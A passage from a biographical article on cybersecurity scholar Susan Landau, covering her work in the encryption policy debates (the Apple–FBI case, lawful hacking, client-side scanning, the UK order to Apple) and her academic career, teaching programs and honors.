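The FBI had chosen a favorable case. The user was dead, his employer, the county, owned the phone and had consented, and Apple could keep the software and restrict it to that one phone. Landau testified before the House Judiciary Committee on March 1, 2016 that the danger would spread to other phones. Police everywhere had locked phones, she argued, so requests would be frequent, and Apple would have to keep the means of unlocking them ready for use, where someone could eventually steal or misuse it. Apple had argued mainly that the 1789 law did not apply, but it also quoted some of her security points in its court brief.

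Shortly before the hearing, Landau decided that her testimony needed another section, and she and her husband cut short a trip to New York so she could write it. She argued that the FBI was investigating twenty-first-century crimes with twentieth-century technology and needed agents with a deep knowledge of modern communications. The testimony grew into her book *Listening In* (2017), about why people need secure devices.

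The case ended on March 28, 2016, when the FBI got into the phone with a company's help. Preneel (2026), in *The Ongoing Crypto Wars*, puts the price at $900,000 and notes that the phone held almost no useful information. The FBI had told the court that it needed Apple's help, so the outcome supported Landau's view that the FBI lacked skills more than legal powers.

### Lawful hacking

Landau had already proposed an alternative with Bellovin, Blaze and Sandy Clark in *Lawful Hacking* (2014). Even carefully built phones and computers contain flaws. With a warrant, investigators could use an existing flaw to get into a suspect's device, so nobody would have to build a new weakness into everyone else's. *Lawful Hacking* called for legal rules for the practice and a duty to report flaws to the manufacturer. Because repairs take time to reach users, Landau and her coauthors expected investigators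 to make some use of a flaw even after reporting it.

The NSA set a precedent in the late 1990s when, according to Landau, it offered to stop opposing the export of strong encryption in return for more money to break into networks.

The reporting duty is the hardest part to enforce, since an agency that has paid $900,000 for a method has a strong reason to keep it secret. The FBI did not tell Apple how it had unlocked the San Bernardino phone, saying it had not bought the technical details. Secret flaws can also leak. In 2017 the WannaCry attack used a tool stolen from the NSA and disabled hospital computers in Britain. Small police departments also cannot afford the methods that the FBI can. But unlike a master key, lawful hacking limits how many people police can search at once.

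### The case for access

*Law Enforcement and Technology* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes officials' complaint about "warrant-proof" encryption. In the most persuasive form of the argument, officials accept every limit on police power. They object that after investigators have shown probable cause and a judge has approved a search, a company's engineering decision prevents it, even though no legislature voted for that result.

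Landau answers, as in *Privacy on the Line*, that encryption protects public safety too. She also thinks investigators have other sources, such as records of who contacted whom. These can replace some lost evidence, but not the words of a conversation.

Landau tested her position by serving on two panels with people who disagreed with her. One of them, a National Academies committee that included a state police investigator, published *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* in 2018. The report set out eight questions to ask of any proposal, including how well it would work at scale and how it would affect the security of people who were not suspects. It took no position on whether to require access.

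Within months, Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, made a proposal that served as a test. Each phone would encrypt its own passcode so that only the manufacturer could decrypt it. Police holding the phone and a warrant would send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it in a guarded vault and return it. Unlocking the phone this way would permanently freeze its contents. Ozzie's proposal avoided two dangers of Clipper because the government would hold no keys and nobody could search phones remotely or in secret.

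Landau, Bellovin, Blaze and the cryptographers Dan Boneh and Ronald Rivest applied the committee's questions to Ozzie's proposal. Manufacturers already guard the keys that authenticate their software updates, as Ozzie pointed out, but they rarely use those keys. The vault's staff would constantly handle requests from thousands of police agencies in many countries, and would have to recognize the false ones.

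Another computer scientist, Eran Tromer, found a more specific flaw. A thief could copy the encrypted passcode from a stolen phone onto a fake one and arrange for police to seize the fake. The police would obtain the decrypted passcode and type it into the fake phone, which would send it to the thief. A designer might fix that flaw, but the volume of requests would be a problem in any version.

The second panel, convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, included Jim Baker, who had been the FBI's general counsel during the Apple case. The Lawfare Podcast's *Jim Baker and Susan Landau on 'Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward'* presents the panel's 2019 report as an attempt to break a stalemate. The group found no promising way to give police more access to messages in transit. It thought data stored on phones offered a better chance of compromise but endorsed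 no scheme. Landau therefore put her name to a report that left open, at least for further study, a possibility she had argued against.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who had worked at the Justice Department, wrote a paper presenting encryption as a "wicked" problem with no clean solution. Landau was assigned to discuss it at a conference and brought 17 comments. She and Bellovin liked his account of the problem and urged him to cut his proposed solution.

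The two debated again in December 2024, in an episode that Lostri, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024) published as *Susan Landau and Alan Rozenshtein Debate End-to-End Encryption (Again!)*. Rozenshtein said that Landau had won a "pretty conclusive victory." Police had complained less in recent years, which persuaded him that lawful hacking worked better than he had expected. He also described lawful hacking as a truce that satisfies nobody, because police cannot open every phone and security specialists dislike that police can open any at all. He suggested that the truce might depend on companies not improving their security too fast. Landau said people at the NSA had told her that breaking into devices had become somewhat harder.

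A different challenge comes from people who share her opposition to exceptional access. Some cryptographers are trying to design systems that would let governments read particular messages without weakening security for everyone else. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) argues that anyone who defends privacy only as a form of security would have little basis for objecting to such a system. Landau's technical reviews are open to this criticism. They can show that a proposal is unsafe, but if one proved safe, she would need another reason to reject it.

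### Children's safety and client-side scanning

Child-protection groups have a more concrete complaint. Companies find images of child sexual abuse by comparing users' files with databases of known images, and they can't do this on their servers when the files are end-to-end encrypted. The argument is now reaching the courts. *The Next Saga in the End-to-End Encryption Debate*, by Raghavan, Ferraro and colleagues, asks whether platforms that serve minors can still defend encryption as a default after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico.

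In a 2023 article, Landau argued that online child abuse includes several crimes, such as sharing old images, trafficking and live-streamed abuse, and that each calls for different methods. Scanning for known images doesn't detect a new live stream. It does help find people who share those images, though encryption makes it less effective.

In August 2021 Apple announced a way to detect known abuse images while keeping encryption. An iPhone would check photographs against a list of these images before uploading them to Apple's iCloud storage. Searching a user's content on the user's own device is called client-side scanning.

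Landau and thirteen others responded that October with *Bugs in Our Pockets*, which a journal published in 2024. They objected that the technique searches what people possess rather than what they send. A government could add political material to the list, and users would have no practical way to find out. Image matching is also inexact, so an abuser could alter a picture to escape detection, and a malicious sender could create an innocent-looking picture that triggered an alarm. Apple, which had already postponed the plan, dropped it in 2022.

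### Salt Typhoon

In 2024 US officials disclosed that Chinese government hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone companies. A former official told Trusted Future, in *Shane Tews with Jeff Greene, Jim Kohlenberger, Jennifer Huddleston*, that the hackers had reached places where some companies stored CALEA information. Landau explained that China can learn from a list of wiretap targets which of its spies the United States has discovered.

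Some politicians have gone further and said that the hackers came in through the wiretapping system. But Muffett, in *The Dangers Lurking in the U.K.’s Plan for Electronic Eavesdropping*, quotes Landau as saying that they got in through weaknesses in telephone signaling, and that CALEA made the targets easier to identify by centralizing wiretapping. She also said the hackers' access to text messages was apparently a separate breach. If she is right, the intrusions confirm the warning about concentrated targets and undercut the 2006 report's confidence in the telephone companies, but they do not show that the hackers would have failed without CALEA.

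Federal officials responded by advising Americans to use encrypted messaging. The FBI recommended "responsibly-managed encryption," which Landau took to mean encryption with a spare key that somebody else holds.

### The British order to Apple

In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud data anywhere in the world. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the decryption key only on the user's devices. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in response.

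That June, Landau testified at a House Judiciary Committee hearing, published as *Foreign Influence on American's Data Through the Cloud Act* (2025). The 2018 CLOUD Act lets approved countries request data directly from American companies. Another witness said that Britain had made more than 20,000 such requests, compared with 63 by the United States. But the Apple order rested on British law, and Landau said that nothing in the CLOUD Act prevented it, according to Privacy Daily's *Raskin Biggs Ask DOJ to Protect US Encryption Against UK Orders* (2025).

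She told the subcommittee that encryption was a matter of national security. A foreign power might want the unpublished research of a genomics student who had not yet filed a patent, or the messages of a chief executive's son-in-law. She noted that Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States had jointly recommended end-to-end encryption after Salt Typhoon, but Britain had not signed.

In September 2025, Britain narrowed its demand to the backups of its own citizens. Landau, Blaze and Bellovin (2026) applied their usual method to the new demand in *The U.K.’s Plan for Electronic Eavesdropping Poses Cybersecurity Risks*, relying on press reports because the order was secret. They considered two ways to comply.

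- **Keep a spare copy of users' keys.** The collection would attract foreign spies, and other countries would want copies under rules of their own.
- **Turn the feature off for people in Britain.** The phone would have to decide who counts. A visitor might buy an emergency replacement in London, and a citizen with two passports might show the other one. Turning the feature back on after a trip requires the user to set up a new recovery key by hand.

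The authors granted that the loss of the feature would help British police against unsophisticated criminals. They thought it would do little against capable ones, who can avoid cloud backups, and would leave everyone else in the country less protected. In June 2026, the House committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, raised concerns about Britain's secret notices. A letter to the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, called for an immediate review of them, according to Fox News' *UK spy powers draw US scrutiny over alleged Apple encryption backdoor demand*.

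### Contesting automated decisions

Landau has also applied this approach to government use of artificial intelligence. In January 2024 she, Bellovin, the lawyer James Dempsey and the AI researcher Ece Kamar brought together officials, engineers, litigators and civil-society groups for a two-day workshop on how people could challenge decisions that agencies make with automated systems, such as refusals of benefits. Their report, *Challenging the Machine* (2024), recommends that agencies plan for such challenges when they design or buy a system, because a person cannot contest a decision without learning how the agency reached it. Landau had worked on a similar problem in 2021, when she, Bellovin, Blaze and Brian Owsley argued that criminal defendants have a constitutional right to examine the source code of software that produces evidence against them.

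## Academic posts after Sun, the Tufts degree and honours

Landau had applied for very few academic jobs when Sun closed in January 2010. She thought her background in theoretical computer science, her publications and her first law review articles would easily get her a position. She told Yost that in 2010, and for several years afterward, cybersecurity policy "was just not a thing."

Computer science and political science departments each wanted someone from their own field, and Landau said a candidate in the middle "doesn't fit in either school." She had never been a political scientist and, by her own account, was no longer a computer scientist.

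### Radcliffe and Harvard

The Radcliffe Institute at Harvard offered Landau a fellowship for 2010–2011 just before she delivered the manuscript of *Surveillance or Security?* (2011). The fellows included social scientists, humanists, painters and performers, as well as a few scientists and engineers. Their only duties were two talks and two lunches a week. Landau also went to talks at Harvard's school of government and sat in on a course at the law school.

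She then accepted a suggestion to spend 2011–2012 as a visitor in computer science at Harvard while the university decided what to do about cybersecurity policy. She taught a freshman seminar on privacy and realized fairly early that Harvard would not act soon. She won a Guggenheim Fellowship in 2012 and kept applying for academic jobs.

### Google and Worcester

Google had called Landau several times before it tried again around December 2012. She objected that she was not a software engineer, and Google replied that it knew this. She put off the interview until April 2013, when she had to be at Google for a meeting anyway. About halfway through, she decided that the company seemed serious about privacy and began to take the interview seriously. Google hired her as a senior staff privacy analyst. The plan was for her to spend a year in California getting to know the people and projects,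 and then work from home.

That June, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. Landau and Bellovin were at a conference of privacy lawyers, and they gave so many interviews that she missed nearly all of it. She later published two articles on what was significant in the documents. She thought Snowden had acted from ethical motives, but was not sure that she would have disclosed as much.

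Landau left Google after seven months, on good terms. She told Yost that Google's idea of what privacy should be was fairly different from hers, and declined to elaborate.

Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI), in central Massachusetts, had meanwhile opened a position in cybersecurity policy. Landau probably started there in 2014, given her dates at Google. She told Yost that her post was in the department of social science and policy. After about a year, she thought, WPI added an appointment in computer science, but at zero percent, so it made up no part of her job. She taught cyber law, privacy technology and case studies in cybersecurity.

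WPI gave her tenure, but she soon found it less stimulating than she wanted. It was also less convenient than she had hoped, given that she lived in western Massachusetts and worked with people in Boston. WPI encouraged her to stay, but she left.

### The Bridge Professorship

Tufts hired Landau from WPI to start in the fall of 2017, according to The Tufts Daily's *Tufts hires Bridge Professor to specialize in cybersecurity* (2017). As Bridge Professor, she divided her time between the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy and the computer science department in the School of Engineering. She was the second person to hold such a post at Tufts, according to the school's *Bridging Fletcher and Computer Science*. The post suited Landau, whom single departments had found hard to place, because both schools took part in the search and wanted someone who combined their fields.

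Landau believed that Tufts had hired her for research and teaching, and apparently nobody had told her that she would also have to build a degree. At nine o'clock on her first morning, Fletcher's dean called her in and asked when she would launch the master's degree in cybersecurity and public policy. She told Yost that she "wasn't smart enough" to ask how her other responsibilities would change. The idea predated her arrival. Months earlier, Ming Chow, who taught computer science at Tufts, had told The Tufts Daily that the university hoped to create master's programs, perhaps a doctorate, and eventually a joint center.

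### The master's degree

Landau developed the program with support from Chow and Kathleen Fisher, the computer science chair. Tufts announced it in September 2019 and admitted the first students for fall 2020. Landau directed it from 2019 to 2023.

The degree takes two kinds of student. Some have a background in policy, which can mean law, economics, political science or international relations. Others come from computer science or information technology. Everyone must have taken a programming course before starting. The rules in Tufts University's *MS in Cybersecurity and Public Policy* call for at least ten courses over 16 to 24 months, six of them required:

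| Technical courses | Policy courses |
|---|---|
| How Systems Work | Privacy in the Digital Age |
| How Systems Fail | International Cyber Conflict |
| Cyber for Future Policymakers | Cyberlaw and Cyberpolicy, or Cyber in the Civilian Sector |

Cyber for Future Policymakers, formerly called Computer Science for Future Presidents, covers how the internet and encryption work and where the web uses encryption. It also briefly covers topics that policymakers ask about, such as digital identity and quantum computing. Cyber in the Civilian Sector is about the social reasons security is hard to achieve, including crime and problems of regulation.

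Students who already know the technical material can replace those courses with more advanced ones. The technical courses also contain some policy, so a student who skips all three must take an extra course at Fletcher. Every student must take at least three courses in each school. Tufts estimates that tuition for the degree totals $53,970 at 2025–2026 rates.

Landau told Yost that the program cannot make students experts in both fields and instead tries to "grow translators." In group projects she always paired technical and nontechnical students. In EdTech's *Q&A* (2025), she described a class in which a military student could not follow a technical student's explanation. She had the technical student explain it again, three or four times, until the military student understood. The exercise was mainly meant to teach the technical student how to talk to people outside the field.

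Running the degree across two schools was harder. Fletcher and the School of Engineering had never worked together, and in 2023, three years after the first students arrived, Landau said she could not call that part "a complete success yet."

The students have found work in government, business and nonprofit groups. One graduate took a cybersecurity job at a military base, and another joined a firm that advises the Department of Homeland Security. A third interned at the Aspen Institute, a policy organization, and followed his boss to the National Governors Association. The program also placed summer interns at the Citizen Lab in Toronto and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, but failed to place any in 2025. These cases show that employers will hire translators, but they are too few to show whether the degree prepares people better than a conventional one in law or computer science.

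Training researchers in the field has proved harder still. Landau said in 2023 that she had supervised few graduate students and had none at the time, because the work requires both law and technology. Other professors of cybersecurity policy told her that their students also avoided material outside their own discipline. That June she helped run a four-day workshop that taught operating systems, networks and cryptography to young legal scholars and social scientists. She thought it might interest them in the technical side but could not replace a full technical education.

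### Return to computer science

In the fall of 2024, Landau moved fully into the School of Engineering to direct the new Cybersecurity Center for the Public Good. An anonymous $2.6 million gift paid for the center and a colleague's professorship, according to Tufts Now's *Susan Landau will head new research effort* (2024). The center supports research on security and privacy tools that ordinary people can use. It also has a clinic, run by Chow, where students advise local nonprofits, businesses and towns for free. Landau told EdTech that foreign governments had targeted some of the larger nonprofits Chow has helped.

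Tufts University now lists Bridge Professor as a former title of Landau's, but many profiles still use it. She now holds a policy chair in a computer science department, although she once said she was no longer a computer scientist.

### Contact tracing and devices in the home

Landau's book *People Count: Contact-Tracing Apps and Public Health* (2021) began with a phone call early in the COVID-19 pandemic. An acquaintance had been on a ferry with someone who turned out to be infected. That person was now on the same island, and the acquaintance wanted to know where. Landau thought GPS was the wrong tool because the disease seemed to spread mainly indoors, where GPS does not work. She wrote blog posts explaining what GPS, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth could each measure.

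Landau's second line of inquiry came from a member of the Carnegie panel on encryption, who had insisted that new rules must not discriminate, for example by requiring privacy protections that Apple could build but makers of cheaper phones could not afford. Landau applied this idea to contact tracing and wrote an article on equity with two panel members. She then learned that MIT wanted a short book on contact-tracing apps. She already knew the cryptographers who had designed them, so the technology was easy to write about. To learn about the effects on minority communities, she interviewed contact tracers and civil-liberties groups, and she found this the most interesting part of the work.

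Her recent research concerns internet-connected devices in the home. It is part of a five-year, $10 million National Science Foundation program on how to balance convenience against privacy and security, which the school described in *Securing the "internet of things" with Professor Landau*. Landau owns a smart television but does not connect it to the internet. *Cryptography and Cryptography Policy* lists a 2025 paper on privacy when outside technicians repair connected home devices, and a 2026 paper on what would make the devices suitable for homes other than single-family houses.

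### Women in computing

When Landau left Cornell in 1979, she told the mathematics department's ombudsman about a professor's sexism. The ombudsman replied that everyone knew about it, but it was "his own personal issue." A few years later, a faculty member urged her to apply for a job at his university, but the university never interviewed her. She eventually learned that the university had only one opening and had known she was married. In the 1990s she wrote about such obstacles in "Tenure Track, Mommy Track" and "Universities and the Two-Body Problem," the second about academic couples who need two jobs.

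Landau's first lasting project was researcHers, a mailing list for women doing computing research in universities, companies and government laboratories. She started it around 2003, when the women's committee of the Computing Research Association, which had served mainly universities, wanted to include industry and asked her and others for ideas. Organizers used the list to find speakers who could tell graduate students about careers outside universities. Once, two male colleagues asked Landau how to respond when a conference speaker joked that his mother could not understand something. She put the question to the list and passed on 15 replies. The list faded after about ten years, by which time she had handed it over and social media had taken most of its traffic. She also kept a bibliography of women's work in computer science, but stopped when it took more and more time and seemed less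 useful.

She told Yost that she was prouder of GREPSEC, a security and privacy workshop for graduate students who are women or from other underrepresented groups. At a leading security conference, Landau, Hilarie Orman and Terry Benzel saw that the next year's program committee, which chooses the papers, had 40 men and two women. Landau knew of a $15,000 grant for such workshops, with a deadline in a month, and wrote a proposal. By the end of the summer the three had raised $67,000.

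They ran the workshop in 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2019, on the weekend before the same conference, and Michelle Mazurek then took it over. At the conference's opening reception, the organizers noticed that the women students no longer stood at the edge of the room. The students already knew one another, which gave them the confidence to approach other people. This does not show whether the workshop kept more of them in the field.

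Landau also conceived the ACM Athena Lectureship and founded it with the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker. It honors women who have made fundamental contributions to computer science, although Tufts Now's *Susan Landau Receives Prestigious USENIX Lifetime Achievement Award* (2023) describes it as limited to computer security.

### Honors

The dates of the Guggenheim Fellowship and the two halls of fame below come from Cameron (2020), in *Cybersecurity Expert Susan Landau of Tufts*.

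| Year | Honor | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Women of Vision Award, for social impact | Anita Borg Institute for Women and Technology |
| 2012 | Guggenheim Fellowship | Guggenheim Foundation |
| 2015 | Induction into the Cybersecurity Hall of Fame | Cybersecurity Hall of Fame |
| 2018 | Induction into the association's Hall of Fame | Information System Security Association |
| 2023 | Lifetime Achievement Award, with Bellovin and Blaze | USENIX, an association for computing systems |
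| 2024 | Bertrand Russell Prize | American Mathematical Society |

Her book *Privacy on the Line* also won the McGannon Book Award, for social and ethical relevance in communication policy research, and her *Surveillance or Security?* won the Surveillance Studies Book Prize. Landau told Yost that awards for the books she wrote alone pleased her because "they were mine," unlike the awards she shared with Diffie.

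Landau is a fellow of the ACM and of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a separate body, published an article of hers in its journal *Daedalus* in 2016. The Academy's profile, *Susan Landau*, lists both fellowships but no membership in the Academy. The National Academies made her a national associate for her service on their committees.

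USENIX honored Landau, Bellovin and Blaze for research and writing that informs public policy, and for showing that lawyers, judges and legislators need to understand technology. Tufts Now reported that New Jersey courts cited the three scholars' paper on source code when they granted defendants the right to examine the code.

The American Mathematical Society awards the $5,000 Russell Prize every three years to mathematicians or people in related professions whose work promotes good in the world. The society chose Landau for her technical papers, her writing for the public, her briefings of policymakers and her part in national studies, according to its *Bertrand Russell Prize of the AMS*.

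In her response in the 2024 prize booklet of the Joint Mathematics Meetings, Landau recalled that when she entered mathematics in the early 1970s, her colleagues regarded reaching out to the wider world as a distraction from proving deep theorems. The society helped change that when its *Notices* began publishing articles for a broader readership, including her first two on cryptography policy. The prize also had personal meaning for her because Bertrand Russell had founded the Pugwash conferences with Joseph Rotblat.
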